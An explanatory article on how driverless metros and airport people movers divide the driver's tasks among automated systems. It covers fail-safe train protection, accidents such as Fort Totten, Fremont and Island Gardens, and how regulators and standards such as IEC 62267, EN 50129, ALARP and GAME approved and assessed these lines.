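# Driverless metros and airport people movers: how their safety was proved, certified and tested by accidents

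## What the driver did, and what takes over

A driverless metro is an urban railway on which computers drive the trains and nobody on board watches the track ahead. Such lines date from 1981. Smaller automated trains, known as people movers, run on their own guideways, often between airport terminals. Before either kind of line carries passengers, the companies that build and run it have to convince an authority that it is safe enough. They also have to keep it safe as trains wear out and software changes.

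On an ordinary metro, passengers' safety depends heavily on the driver. A driverless railway needs another way to do each of the driver's tasks, so the work starts with a list of them.

### The driver's tasks

The usual list comes from *Railway applications* (2009), a standard engineers know as IEC 62267. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which sets standards for electrical equipment, based it on experience with automated lines already in service.

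To run a train, someone or something has to make sure the points (the movable rails at a junction) are set for its route, keep it a safe distance from other trains and within a safe speed, and make it accelerate and brake. Someone or something also has to watch the track for obstacles and people. At the platform, the job is to work the doors, protect passengers from falling into the gap, and judge when it is safe to leave. Trains also have to enter and leave service. If smoke, a derailment or a call for help interrupts the trip, somebody has to notice and deal with it.

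The IEC grades railways by how they divide these tasks between staff and technical equipment, on a grade of automation (GoA) scale from GoA0 to GoA4.

| Task | GoA0 | GoA1 | GoA2 | GoA3 | GoA4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set a safe route | Staff (system controls points) | System | System | System | System |
| Keep trains apart | Staff | System | System | System | System |
| Keep to a safe speed | Staff | Staff, with partial supervision by system | System | System | System |
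| Accelerate and brake | Staff | Staff | System | System | System |
| Watch the track for obstacles and people | Staff | Staff | Staff | System | System |
| Work the doors, guard the gap, check that departure is safe | Staff | Staff | Staff | Staff or system | System |
| Put trains into and out of service, monitor their condition | Staff | Staff | Staff | Staff | System |
| Detect and handle emergencies | Staff | Staff | Staff | Staff | System, control-centre staff or both |

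At GoA0 the driver drives on sight, as a tram driver does in a street. At GoA1 the driver obeys signals and the signalling equipment supervises the driving. At GoA2 the train accelerates and brakes by itself, while a driver in the front cab watches the track and is responsible for departure. GoA3 is the first grade at which nobody watches the track from the front, although an attendant still rides along and may work the doors. A GoA4 train runs with no staff on board. The IEC uses "driverless" only for GoA3 and calls GoA4 "unattended", but in common use "driverless" covers both.

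Copies of the table sometimes differ. The one in the Office of Rail and Road's *Goal-setting Principles for Railway Health and Safety* (2024), guidance from Britain's rail regulator, assigns acceleration and braking at GoA2 to staff. The IEC's original table and definition of GoA2 both assign them to the system.

Even unattended operation, the last column, leaves work for people. In the talk *Safety Aspects in Unattended Train Operation (UTO)*, Senk (2024), chief technology officer of Vienna's metro operator, used the phrase "Driverless ≠ Humanless" and listed staff who constantly patrol the line among the operator's emergency measures.

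The IEC standard does not cover people movers that run entirely inside an airport, unless the transport authority asks for it to apply. An airport shuttle can therefore open under different rules from a metro that uses much the same technology.

### Train protection and train operation

The automation on these railways has two layers. Automatic train protection, the safety layer, enforces speed limits and separation between trains, and applies the brakes when a train breaches them. Automatic train operation, the driving layer, starts, runs and stops the train within those limits.

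A train on Washington's Red Line, running in automatic mode at GoA2 from Takoma to the next station, Fort Totten, shows how they fit together. At Takoma the operator checks that the doors are clear and closed. Train protection uses electrical circuits in the rails to detect whether the track ahead is free, and sends the train a speed command, at most 55 mph on this stretch. Train operation then does what a driver would do, applying power to bring the train up towards the permitted speed and holding it there. If the train in front is still standing at the Fort Totten platform, protection lowers the speed command, eventually to 0 mph, and train operation brakes in response. If it brakes too late or too little, protection applies the brakes itself. Once the platform is free, protection raises the speed command again, and train operation takes the train in and stops it at the right spot.

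A human can take over from the driving layer while the safety layer keeps working. On the same line an operator can drive in manual mode, and according to the NTSB (the National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator) a constant command of 0 mph stops the train in both automatic and manual mode. A manual train that has lost its commands may continue only with the control centre's permission, and the equipment then limits it to 14 mph.

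Engineers demand far stronger evidence for train protection than for train operation, because a protection fault can cause a collision, while an operation fault causes a jerky ride or a train that overshoots the platform. They grade this evidence by safety integrity level, from 1 to 4. Driverless running also moves some checks from staff to the system. The Office of Rail and Road expects a GoA4 train to stay at the platform until the system has positive confirmation that every door is closed, secured and clear, a check that staff make at GoA2. Many newer lines use communications-based train control (CBTC), in which trains report their position by radio or a similar link and receive a continuously updated limit on how far they can travel, but these lines still separate train operation from train protection.

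The Washington Metrorail Safety Commission's *Automatic Train Protection Safety Event at Addison Road Station November 14 2024* (2025) describes two operators who ran a train without noticing that its automatic protection was cut out. A train without protection handles like any other until something goes wrong, so its absence is easy to miss. On a line with nobody in the cab, the check that protection is working has to be automatic.

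### Fail-safe design

Protection equipment breaks too, so railway engineers design it to be fail-safe, meaning that a fault leads to a safe state, usually a stopped train.

The brake is the simplest case. In outline, a strong spring presses the brake pads on, and an electric current holds the spring back while the train runs. To stop the train, the control equipment cuts the current. The current also stops if a wire breaks, a battery dies or the computer supplying it fails, so each of these faults stops the train. If the brake instead needed current to grip, a broken wire would leave the train running normally with no brake, and nobody would find out until they needed it.

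The safe arrangement causes some stops for trivial reasons, and stopping can be harmful in some places. If a passenger pulls an alarm on an unattended train between stations, the Office of Rail and Road wants controllers to direct the train to the next suitable point or station, where help can reach it.

Train detection follows the same logic as the brake. A track circuit feeds a signal into the rails at one end of a section, and a receiver picks it up at the other. A train's wheels short-circuit the rails, so the receiver gets no signal and the equipment treats the section as occupied. A dead transmitter or a broken wire has the same effect, so the usual faults keep trains out of the section.

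On 22 June 2009 this arrangement failed between Takoma and Fort Totten. The NTSB found that the track circuit modules had developed a parasitic oscillation, a stray signal that mimicked the valid one, and the circuit stopped detecting train 214 while the train was on it. Train 214 lost its speed commands and stopped, as it should under a fail-safe design. Train 112 was following in automatic mode. Its speed command dropped from 55 mph to 0, then returned to 55 mph after 39 seconds. Train 112 then accelerated and struck train 214, killing nine people, including its own operator.

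The circuit was fail-safe if a signal was missing, but it had no protection against a false one. A fail-safe design covers only the faults its designers foresaw, and it stays safe only while maintenance catches the rest. The NTSB criticised the manufacturer for providing no maintenance plan that would have detected the stray signal. It also found that Washington's operator had devised a better circuit test after two near-collisions in 2005, but that none of the technicians the NTSB interviewed knew of the test.

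The crash was caused by a fault in the protection system, but Washington responded by turning off automatic driving. Automatic driving returned to the Red Line in 2024 and to the other lines in 2025, according to *The transit world is where innovation goes to die* (2026), an Associated Press report published in Fortune. The operator's chief executive told the AP that the crash had nothing to do with automatic driving but had "paralyzed" automation plans for years.

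### The safety case and the backup that no document listed

A safety case is a document that sets out all these arrangements and presents the argument and evidence that the system is safe enough for a stated use. For the doors, the claim might be that a train cannot leave with one open. The argument might be that every door has a contact in the circuit that holds the brakes off, so an open door keeps the brakes on. As evidence, the supplier would offer an analysis of the circuit and records of tests in which engineers held each door open in turn. Outsiders tend to overlook the stated use, which ties the argument to one type of train, one version of the software and a certain frequency of inspection. A change to any of these can invalidate the argument. Suppliers give operators such limits as formal conditions, and Senk tells operators to take every necessary one into account.

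A safety case can cover only the tasks that somebody has identified, and drivers do more than the standard lists. *Hidden roles of the train driver* (2011) reports three linked studies of drivers' work in Helsinki, carried out when the city planned to fully automate its metro in 2014. Besides operating the train and its doors, the drivers anticipated, interpreted and reacted to events around them, and linked the different people who keep the metro running. The researchers concluded that full automation could lower the quality of service and raise safety issues if planners did not account for these roles.

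The Office of Rail and Road points out that drivers notice track defects and severe weather, and respond to how people behave. A driver who feels a rough joint and reports it, or who slows because someone is swaying near the platform edge, is a safeguard that no hazard list mentions. These acts leave little record because there is no accident to investigate, so planners have trouble measuring the safeguards they are about to remove.

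The British regulator asks for substitutes that perform at least as well as the driver did. For example, when unattended running has stopped for more than 24 hours, its guidance calls for a train to run the whole line under automatic control, without passengers, to confirm that the line is clear. It also calls for the system to detect slippery rails, which a driver would feel as the wheels slid.

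A driver is a limited backup. After the Fort Totten collision, investigators found the emergency brake button in train 112 pressed down, so its operator had evidently reacted, but too late to prevent the crash. At GoA2, drivers also have little to do, which makes it hard to stay alert. The *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report* (2026), from the European Union's rail research partnership, Europe's Rail, found in a desktop analysis of Swedish conditions that drivers at GoA2 do more monitoring and are more exposed to underload, fatigue, boredom and loss of skill. A metro that goes from GoA2 to GoA4 therefore probably gives up a less effective backup than one that goes straight from GoA1 to GoA4.

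Helsinki has not moved to full automation. *Improving metro capacity and reliability*, by the city's transport operator Kaupunkiliikenne, describes replacing control systems more than 40 years old. The operator has left the decision on driverless trains for later, since full automation would probably need further investment in the core tunnels and all the underground stations.

### Why a closed track helps

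Replacing the driver of a road vehicle is much harder than replacing the driver of a train. The IEC standard applies to trains on an exclusive guideway, meaning one that a single transport system uses without interference from others. Rails fix the path, so the control system chooses only speed. Nearly everything that moves on the line is another train under the same control. Hunter and McDermid (2022) also note in *Investigating Human Error Within GoA-2 Metro Lines* that a set path makes a vehicle's surroundings easier to account for.

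Stopping can serve as the safe state for many train faults because signalling holds back the next train, whereas a car that halts in a motorway lane becomes a hazard to the traffic behind it.

At 55 mph, with a typical metro braking rate of one metre per second squared, a train needs about 300 metres to stop, and it cannot swerve. A driver in a curved tunnel often cannot see that far. Metros therefore relied on signalling to keep trains apart, and on fences and tunnel walls to keep people out, long before driverless trains. Driverless lines use the same defences and depend on them more.

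The track is never completely closed off. The IEC standard has clauses on work zones, flooding and even level crossings, and at every open platform edge passengers are one step from the track.

### Where driverless lines run in 2026

*Global Metro Figures 2024* (2025), from UITP, the international association of public transport, gives the newest world count, for the end of 2023. Sixty urban areas then had at least one GoA4 line, up from 13 in 2000. These lines totalled 2,279 km, or 11% of the world's metro length, and their length had grown by three quarters in three years. Two thirds of it was in Asia-Pacific and 15% in Europe. The survey includes only eight people movers, so it doesn't show how many airport shuttles there are.

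China has built many driverless lines since then. On 30 June 2026 it had 71 in 25 cities, according to Chinese metro association figures that 毛 and 包 (2026) cite in *越来越多中国城市应用全自动无人驾驶地铁*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua. These lines totalled 2,073.8 km, of which 1,925.2 km ran at GoA4. Tianjin has since opened its first GoA4 line, which is about 23 km long and has 21 stations.

The world total for 2026 can only be estimated. *Unlocking the Full Potential of Automated Metro*, a study by the international metro operator RATP Dev, puts the GoA4 network above 2,300 km, but it relies on a market analysis from February 2024 and includes only 1,000 km for China. If the Chinese association's figure replaces that one, the study's regional figures add up to roughly 3,300 km.

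*No Need to Wait*, in which the Effective Transit Alliance, a New York advocacy group, argues for an automated line there, puts the automated share of new rapid transit lines on fully separate tracks at 73% in 2025. Older networks change more slowly. In Britain, London's Docklands Light Railway has run without drivers since 1987, nominally at GoA3, and Glasgow is upgrading its nineteenth-century subway to make GoA4 possible.

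The United States has fallen behind in driverless transit, and Fortune reports that almost every American mass transit system still needs a driver or operator on board. The exceptions include Honolulu's elevated line, which will be 19 miles long when complete, the 1980s systems in Detroit and Miami, the Las Vegas monorail and airport shuttles. Washington has advanced a plan to fully automate the Red Line and Los Angeles is studying a new automated line, but both are years away.

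## How the first driverless lines won approval

The IEC's list of driving tasks dates from 2009, when airport shuttles had already run without staff for almost 40 years and metros for more than 25. The authorities that approved those early lines had no common standard, so each decided what evidence to require and how long staff should stay on the trains.

### Airport shuttles

Tampa's airport in Florida has used automatic shuttles since 1971 to carry passengers between the main terminal and the buildings where they board aircraft. *Tampa, Florida Airport People Movers* describes a simple layout in which each shuttle, of one or two cars, runs back and forth on its own track, and the platform edge has doors like those of a lift. The shuttle cannot run into another train and the doors keep passengers off the track, so the layout removes much of what a driver would have to watch for. Passengers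 were also used to riding in lifts without an attendant.

The Tampa and Seattle-Tacoma airports approved their driverless shuttles themselves. According to *The Tampa and Seattle-Tacoma Airport Transit Systems* (1975), the authorities that owned and operated the shuttles had accepted them, both systems had excellent safety records, and the public rode the driverless cars routinely. That record helped later buyers, but it cannot explain why Tampa opened its shuttle, because no record existed yet.

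American transit owners normally approved their own lines. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Automatic Train Control in Rail Rapid Transit* (1976), a study for the US Congress, found that most public transit agencies regulated their own safety. Most state commissions were set up between 1900 and 1910 to control the prices of private monopolies, and few had ever worked on safety. The operator's engineers tested a new line with help from consultants and the manufacturers. State agencies sometimes watched tests or read the results but rarely ran their own, and federal agencies took no part.

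States had practical reasons not to employ their own testers. Few people had the skills to test automatic train control, and operators and manufacturers could pay them more than a state could. Most states with a rapid transit system had only one, so a separate team would have had little to do. The Office of Technology Assessment also saw a danger that operators would shorten acceptance tests or put some off until after opening, because the tests come at the end of a project that is usually late. A state agency under the same political pressure may go along.

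By 1976 about nine automated guideway systems in the United States ran without a human controller on board. The Office of Technology Assessment considered the safety of their design generally established, but it doubted that the experience would transfer to metros, which had higher speeds, larger trains and more complicated junctions. The Dallas/Fort Worth airport shuttle had a top speed of 17 mph, compared with 80 mph on the new metro around San Francisco. When Pittsburgh planned Skybus, a rubber-tyred urban line with no crew on board, the federal transport department had its research centre examine the control system while the line was in preliminary design.

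### The accident at Fremont

San Francisco's metro, Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART), opened in September 1972. Computers drove the trains, but each carried one operator, so BART was never driverless and would be classed today as GoA2. It was the first large test of whether a regulator could judge automatic train control.

California was an exception to self-regulation. State law gave its Public Utilities Commission power over BART's safety equipment and procedures, required it to inspect the construction work, and allowed it to order changes. Cooney and McCleary (1977) called this power unusual in *Public Utilities Commission Review of Rapid Transit Safety*, a report from the office that advises the state's legislature on spending. Boston, New York, Chicago, Washington and Atlanta had no comparable outside check.

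Before BART opened, the commission required an acceptance test of its train detection and control system. The equipment failed to detect trains adequately under certain conditions. The commission still let BART open, on condition that staff kept trains apart by a manual procedure.

On 2 October 1972, a few weeks after BART opened, a train failed to stop at the Fremont terminus and ran past the platform into a pile of sand that BART had put there for such an event. Friedlander (1975), in *Fixing BART*, traced the overrun to a faulty crystal oscillator, a component that keeps a circuit's frequency steady. The oscillator was part of the automatic train operation equipment, and its fault caused a wrong speed command.

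The manual procedure could not have helped at Fremont, where the danger was the end of the track rather than another train. The operator on board did not prevent the overrun either. The sand stopped the train, and it was the only safeguard on the line that did not depend on a correct command.

Friedlander's March 1973 article *Bigger bugs in Bart?* described two of the reviews that followed. The Post report found that the system was not completely safe. A report by the research institute Battelle identified unsafe conditions that could arise if several train detection circuits failed at once. Friedlander concluded that BART had to modify and redesign the control system before it could run a full service. A panel of experts later led BART to add a backup to its automatic train protection, for about a million dollars.

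The most disputed review came from the NTSB, the federal accident investigator. Its *Safety Methodology in Rail Rapid Transit System Development*, published in August 1973, examined both the failed part and how BART and its contractors had managed safety. It recommended that the industry replace the fail-safe concept with an organised programme of safety management and engineering for the whole system.

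Transit engineers objected, according to the Office of Technology Assessment. Some argued that the fail-safe principle was adequate if applied correctly, and that experience had proved it. Others thought the NTSB had only restated the analysis that fail-safe designers already did. But a 1974 study by the transport department's research centre concluded that it was "literally impossible to achieve fail-safe design in a large complex control system".

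The Fremont accident supports part of the NTSB's case, because the fault gave the train a wrong command instead of stopping it, as the stray signal did at Fort Totten in 2009. Such faults justify analysing the whole system, but not giving up fail-safe parts. The Office of Technology Assessment thought the proposed programme might be better described as a supplement to fail-safe design, and engineers have since used both.

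### Permission in steps

After the Fremont accident, the Californian commission held a hearing, and from early 1973 it had two specialists working on BART full time. It then approved services one at a time. A computer system replaced the manual procedure for keeping trains apart, but only after the commission had approved the change. In 1974 the commission required modifications to that system before trains could carry passengers under the bay. BART would have to install a more advanced system before it could add its next major service, direct trains between Richmond and Daly City.

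In January 1975 a BART train was in a fatal collision with a maintenance vehicle, and trains collided in a yard. The Office of Technology Assessment attributed the first collision to errors by the vehicle's driver and the control centre's supervisor, not to the automatic equipment. That July the commission set up a six-person rapid transit section. By 1977 the section had eight authorised posts and an annual budget of about $282,000, and Cooney and McCleary credited it with part of BART's good safety record in the preceding years.

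Their report also said that BART had to show that a change was safe, and that the commission could reject a proposal simply because it lacked a clear framework and enough supporting detail. The commission's job was to state the criteria, review the analysis and audit daily operation. They considered whether the commission should also set a maximum probability of collision, but doubted that anyone could produce such a number. They asked instead for "a high level of confidence that collisions are extremely unlikely".

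### Japan removes staff gradually

Japanese operators began with empty trains. In 1976 Sapporo ran its subway trains unattended, but only inside the depot. In 1981 Kobe and Osaka opened automated guideway lines, where small rubber-tyred trains run on elevated tracks.

Both began running unattended after 1981, the year histories often give, according to a list in the Japanese transport ministry's *無人で自動運転を行う鉄軌道の事故防止に関する検討会* (2019), the papers of a meeting on preventing accidents on unmanned railways.

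| Line | Opened | Unattended running began | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kobe, Port Island | February 1981 | August 1982 | 18 months |
| Osaka, Nanko Port Town | March 1981 | October 1991 | 10 years 7 months |
| Yokohama, Kanazawa Seaside | July 1989 | April 1994 | 4 years 9 months |
| Kobe, Rokko Island | February 1990 | June 1990 | 4 months |
| Tokyo, Yurikamome | November 1995 | November 1995 | None |
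| Aichi, Linimo | March 2005 | April 2006 | 13 months |
| Tokyo, Nippori-Toneri | March 2008 | March 2008 | None |

The ministry does not explain why some lines ran with staff for longer than others before going unattended, but the dates suggest that experience played a part. Kobe's first line ran with staff for 18 months and its second for four, apparently because the operator could rely on its own experience. By 1995 a new line in Tokyo could open without staff. Linimo, which came later, still ran with staff for its first year. It is a magnetic levitation line, so less of the earlier experience applied to it, and its unattended running excludes the 1.4 km in tunnel.

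The Kobe and Osaka lines opened a month apart with similar trains and platform doors, yet Osaka kept staff on board nine years longer, a difference that technology cannot explain. After an accident in October 1993, Osaka put attendants back on its trains until February 2000.

In *Measures for Ensuring the Safety and Security of Automated Operation*, Mizuma explains the two parts of the technical argument for running trains without staff. The first was that train protection would still brake the train if the automatic driving system went wrong. The second was that elevated lines are easier than tunnels to monitor with equipment and to evacuate. Japanese subways therefore kept a driver to watch the track and guide an evacuation, while elevated lines went on to run unattended.

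Japan had no driverless subway until 2005, when Fukuoka opened the Nanakuma line at GoA3. The line's engineers compared the driver's tasks and the possible hazards under each kind of operation, and aimed to make the line as safe as existing Japanese railways. Mizuma calls this the first safety analysis of driverless operation on a Japanese subway.

### Lille and Vancouver

Lille, in northern France, opened Europe's first driverless metro in 1983, and Vancouver's SkyTrain followed in the winter of 1985–86. Both cities built new lines on their own tracks, with trains and control systems designed together for driverless operation, so neither had to fit automation around old stations or mixed traffic.

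Lille put doors along its platforms, as Kobe and Osaka had done, while Vancouver left its platforms open and installed equipment to detect anyone who got onto the track. Doors prevent a fall, but detection only helps if the train still has room to stop. No common standard determined which to use, and both systems went into service.

### Docklands and the overrun at Island Gardens

The 1984 Act that authorised London's Docklands Light Railway set out how it would be approved. London Transport had to submit its plans, including those for signalling and rolling stock, to the transport secretary. The Railway Inspectorate, the government's railway safety body, assessed and approved them on the minister's behalf. The government described this procedure in Parliament in 1991, when an MP asked what assessment it had made of driverless trains before choosing them (Hansard, 1991).

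The *London Docklands Railway (Lewisham) Act 1993*, a later Act for an extension, required such plans to cover track, tunnels, platforms, rolling stock, lighting, signalling, ventilation and traction power. These are all structures or equipment, and the Act has no separate entry for how the railway would staff its trains.

The Underground's arrangements were looser still. When it planned to run deep tunnel lines with one person on each train, it showed the inspectors its plans and demonstrated them. Hansard's *London Underground one man operation* (1987) records that the inspectors were satisfied and that the minister did not have to approve the method of operation. The Underground and the inspectorate had agreed the criteria for the same change on the Piccadilly line.

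The inspectors had no long record of the Docklands trains to examine. In *Docklands Light Railway. A revolution in railway engineering*, Kemp (1988) called the line the first railway designed specifically for control by distributed microprocessors, meaning many small computers instead of one central machine. Kemp worked for GEC, one of the companies that built the line.

Test trains had been running for about four months when, on the evening of 10 March 1987, one failed to stop at Island Gardens, the southern terminus. It broke through a barrier and came to rest with one end hanging off the viaduct, 20 feet above the ground. The three people on board were unhurt. London Reconnections' *Blast from the Past* reprints a newspaper report in which a neighbour described the barrier as "three bits of angle iron holding three red lights".

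The transport website London Reconnections, citing the trade magazine *Modern Railways*, attributes the accident to an unauthorised test carried out before the builders had made key changes at the station, including the protection at the end of the track. The train was being driven manually. The website concludes that the finished automatic system and proper buffers would probably have prevented the accident.

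That is likely, but the overrun is poor evidence for or against automatic driving, since the automatic system was not controlling the train. It shows a weakness in how tests were controlled. At Fremont, sand stopped an automatic train that had received a wrong command. At the Island Gardens terminus, the equivalent safeguard was unfinished, but nobody prevented a test train from running there.

The companies building the railway investigated the accident themselves, with the inspectorate closely involved, as the minister told Parliament on 6 April (Hansard, 1987). The inspectorate was due to finish inspecting the railway on 22 April and report soon afterwards. The contractors still had some tests to complete, but the minister saw no reason to expect a delay to the summer opening.

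The Queen opened the Docklands Light Railway on 30 July 1987, sitting at the front and pretending to drive, according to Londonist's *Untold Stories Of The DLR's Early Years*. Every train has carried a member of staff since passenger service began that August. In its entry on a 2009 derailment, *Recommendation(s) Status*, a British list of accident recommendations, still refers to agents on board driving trains by hand.

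Britain did not treat the first months of service as a further stage of approval. In October 1987 an MP asked for a special study of the railway's first two months. Hansard records that the minister declined, saying that the chief inspector received reports of notifiable accidents and investigated where necessary, and that the railway's management was responsible for safe operation.

### Experience or calculation?

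People in the industry sometimes say that authorities accepted the early lines because of their service record, not a calculation of risk. There is good evidence that they did not rely on such a calculation. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded in 1976 that no method or criterion then used in the transit industry could establish the absolute safety of automatic train control. Californian officials doubted that a numerical limit on collisions was possible. Fukuoka's later analysis used existing railways as its benchmark.

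Engineers had long experience of automatic train protection on lines with drivers. In Chicago, where some track had signals and some did not, there were 35 collisions and 52 derailments between 1965 and 1974. Human error contributed to every collision and to 31 of the derailments. Automatic protection with signals in the cab contributed to one accident, on the first day of a new extension, when the equipment failed to switch on and the driver did not notice. This record was good evidence that automatic protection prevented accidents.

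Operators had much less experience with automated driving than with automated protection. The Office of Technology Assessment could find only two American metros that had automated much more than protection. One was a single line that had run for six years, the other was BART, and both had staff on board. The Office compared passenger injuries on these two with those on the manually driven trains of New York and Chicago and found no real difference, but warned that each operator defined injuries differently.

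A short period of service could not prove that a line was safe from rare disasters either. The Office of Technology Assessment put deaths from faults in train control, manual or automatic, at about one per billion passengers. A line carrying 20 million passengers a year would need 50 years to carry a billion. In 18 months, the time Kobe took, it would carry 30 million. Even if its death rate from such faults were 30 times the American average, it would have about a 40% chance of having no such deaths in that time.

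Service with staff on board could reveal more common problems, such as trains that stop in the wrong place, doors that trap bags and false alarms. Passengers are also hurt most often in the first months. On new American lines, accident rates in the first year were three or four times those of established systems. At BART, injuries from closing doors fell from 5.5 per million passengers in the first year to 1.6 about a year and a half later. The Office of Technology Assessment thought passengers' inexperience contributed more to these early accidents than automation did. The higher early risk is a good reason to keep staff on board for a while, even though 18 months without an accident is little evidence about the risk of collisions.

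The lines won approval in different ways. Kobe's dates fit the claim best. The Californian commission relied mainly on tests, reviews and conditions, though it also learned from accidents. London's inspectors approved new technology on the basis of plans and an inspection, before it had carried passengers. By the time Paris opened Line 14 in 1998, the argument for safety had changed. The line ran at GoA4 (unattended operation) from its first day, and its supplier had backed the safety software with a mathematical proof.

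### What the IEC standard kept

The IEC standard reflects several early choices, but it usually specifies a task that the railway must perform rather than a particular device. Kobe, Osaka and Lille chose platform doors, while the standard's table requires the system to protect passengers as they move between platform and train. Vancouver's approach can also meet that requirement if its operator can show that it works.

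The standard also separates GoA3 from GoA4 by whether an attendant rides on the train. The early Japanese operators removed the attendant as the last step in opening a line. The table describes only the final arrangement, so it does not set how long staff should ride before they are removed.

The grades-of-automation table allows the system, control-centre staff or both to respond to emergencies at GoA4, the unattended grade. The airport shuttles already worked this way. By 1976 the American industry regarded a two-way voice link with passengers as mandatory on unattended vehicles, because without one the control centre cannot help the people on board.

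The rule that BART had to prove its own changes safe continues in the safety case. The IEC also still separates metros from people movers by exempting airport shuttles. In 1977 Cooney and McCleary noticed that a people mover planned for central Los Angeles might fall outside the state commission's supervision simply because a different body could operate it. They recommended that the commission supervise every rapid transit operator in California, including the people mover's.

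## Listing the hazards and setting the safety target

An operator that has to show its railway is safe, as BART did from 1973, needs a list of hazards and a limit on how often each may occur. Engineers usually work these out with two European standards. EN 50126 covers a railway project from first concept to decommissioning, and EN 50129 covers the electronic systems that control trains. The IEC has international counterparts, which it expects builders of driverless lines to use alongside IEC 62267, its standard for such lines.

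The project team first defines the railway and its boundaries. It then lists the hazards, decides how much risk is acceptable, sets a maximum rate for each hazard, and divides that rate among the functions that prevent the hazard.

The European standard for the electronics, CENELEC's *EN 50129* (2026), replaced the 2018 edition in May 2026. Countries have until 31 May 2029 to withdraw conflicting national standards. The new edition has more on cybersecurity, software tools and safety tests, and its annex on safety integrity levels is still binding.

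### Drawing the boundary

The analysis starts by describing the railway without reference to its technology. The 2018 edition of EN 50129 (NEN, 2018) requires the team to define the system's functions, its interfaces with everything around it, and how staff will operate and maintain it. For driverless lines, IEC divides the railway into stations, trains and the guideway between stations, with variants for sidings and level crossings. It also lists what the railway must protect: passengers, staff, outside emergency services, the public and property.

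The IEC standard covers only the tasks that a driver or attendant would otherwise perform. It excludes construction work, cable-drawn systems, most security issues and the airport shuttles already mentioned (American people movers have their own standard, ASCE 21). When a city converts an existing line, the standard also excludes the risks the line already had.

That last exclusion can cause trouble. A wide gap at a curved platform is an existing risk, but the railway controlled it partly by having the driver look back along the train before leaving. If the team excludes the gap because it was there before, nobody may examine what replaces the driver's check. The standard has a separate clause on upgrades, but the safety regulator decides whether to apply the standard to them.

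The boundary also determines what counts as a hazard. For the metro as a whole, one hazard is that two trains come too close together. The company that supplies the train protection draws the boundary around its own equipment, so its hazard is that the equipment lets a train travel too far. That hazard is a cause in the analysis of the whole metro. Engineers use this link to connect the analyses of different suppliers, and they can miss a hazard where there is a gap between two suppliers' boundaries.

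A supplier that develops a product for many cities also has to make assumptions about places it has never seen, for example that staff will test a sensor every day. Under EN 50129, the supplier adds these assumptions to the formal conditions in the safety case, unless the buyer's procedures already cover them.

### Listing the hazards

Engineers first look for hazards using checklists and accident records. They then try to foresee what has not happened yet by brainstorming, asking structured "what if" questions, or reviewing how each part might fail and what would follow. EN 50129 treats the two approaches as complementary.

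Much of the experience needed to identify hazards on a driverless line is already in IEC 62267, which lists hazardous situations under the driver's tasks. Suzuki (2025) counts 67 of them in *Safety Analysis and Design Improvement for Semi-Automatic Train Operation (STO)*, a master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The analysis behind the list drew on automated lines in North America, Europe and Asia, and IEC (2011) published it as a technical report, TR 62267-2.

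The report's table traces each hazard from its cause to the accident. An entry for a passenger who is caught between the train and the platform doors could look like this, with safeguards that Suzuki takes from IEC 62267:

| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| Driver's task | Prevent injuries between platform and train |
| Hazard | A person stands between the closed platform doors and the train |
| Cause | The platform doors close behind a passenger who failed to board |
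| Trigger | The train departs |
| Accident | The train crushes or drags the person |
| Possible safeguards | A narrower gap, sensors in the gap, doors that cannot close while someone is there, emergency stop switches on the platform and the train |

Listing the cause and trigger separately shows where a safeguard can act. A narrower gap removes the cause, while a sensor blocks only the trigger and so depends on the train responding to its signal.

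The table lists possible safeguards but does not specify which to use or what level of risk is acceptable. The transport authority, in agreement with the safety regulator, may also decide that a hazard needs no safeguard because the risk is already tolerable.

The IEC calls its list a minimum, and each project has to add the hazards of its own site and design. The main text of IEC 62267 has tables for obstacles and people on the track, doors, departure, trains entering or leaving service, train faults and emergencies. It has no table for collisions between trains, because signalling already prevents them on lines with drivers. A team that used only these tables would miss one of the worst accidents a metro can have. TR 62267-2 does have headings for safe movement and for driving.

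EN 50129 warns that a list of hundreds of hazards usually means the study was badly designed, except in very large projects, because trivial hazards take up time needed for the serious ones. Teams therefore rank the hazards by risk and record them in a hazard log, which they update until the railway closes.

People outside the project can find hazards the engineers missed. The Office of Rail and Road's *Responses to ORR’s January 2022 consultation on draft Goal Setting Principles* includes comments from ASLEF, the British train drivers' union, on the regulator's draft guidance for unattended trains. These trains normally have manual controls behind a locked panel. ASLEF pointed out that under the draft a train could set off without checking that the panel was shut. It wanted an open panel to stop the train or at least alert the control centre.

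New hazards also appear during design, particularly when the technology is unfamiliar. EN 50129 requires the supplier to report them to the railway, which decides whether each one matters and agrees with the supplier on how to deal with it.

### How safe is safe enough?

No standard sets a universal level of tolerable risk. IEC 61508, the general industrial standard for safety electronics, defines it as risk that is acceptable in a given context "based on the current values of society". EN 50129 leaves the criteria to national law.

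The forerunner of the driverless standard, IEC (2005), named three well-known national tests as examples of local principles. *I.S. EN 50126-2:2017* (2017), the Irish edition of the second part of EN 50126, covers them in an annex that is for information only.

**As low as reasonably practicable (ALARP)** is the British test, and operators have a legal duty to reduce risk to that level. Regulators class some risks as intolerable whatever the benefit and others as broadly acceptable. For risks in between, the operator must keep adding safeguards until the next one would cost grossly more than it is worth. IGEM, the British institution of gas engineers, uses the same three regions and suggests a ceiling of one event in a thousand years for an accident that would kill 12 people. Operators must still look for further safeguards below that ceiling.

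Suppose detectors along a line would cost £10 million and prevent three deaths over the line's life. If the operator values each prevented death at £2 million, the benefit is £6 million. The detectors cost more than that, but not grossly more, so the operator would probably have to install them. Under this test, a rich project with cheap options therefore has to do more than one where every improvement is expensive, and two equally risky lines can face different requirements.

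**Globally at least equivalent** is the French test, known as GAME from its French initials. A new system must be at least as safe overall as existing systems that do a comparable job. "Globally" means that a project can offset a loss in one place with a gain in another. For example, a line without staff may take longer to help a sick passenger but prevent more people from falling onto the track. The test suits driverless metros because many lines now exist for comparison, and it resembles the benchmark used at Fukuoka. It is less useful for a project that is the first of its kind. It also does not require a project to be safer than its predecessors, even when an improvement would be cheap.

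**Minimum endogenous mortality (MEM)** comes from Germany. It starts from the death rate of the people least likely to die, children of about 5 to 15 in rich countries. The usual calculation puts this rate at 2 in 10,000 a year. A new technical system must not add noticeably to it. Since a person may be exposed to about 20 such systems, each may add one twentieth of the rate, or 1 in 100,000 a year.

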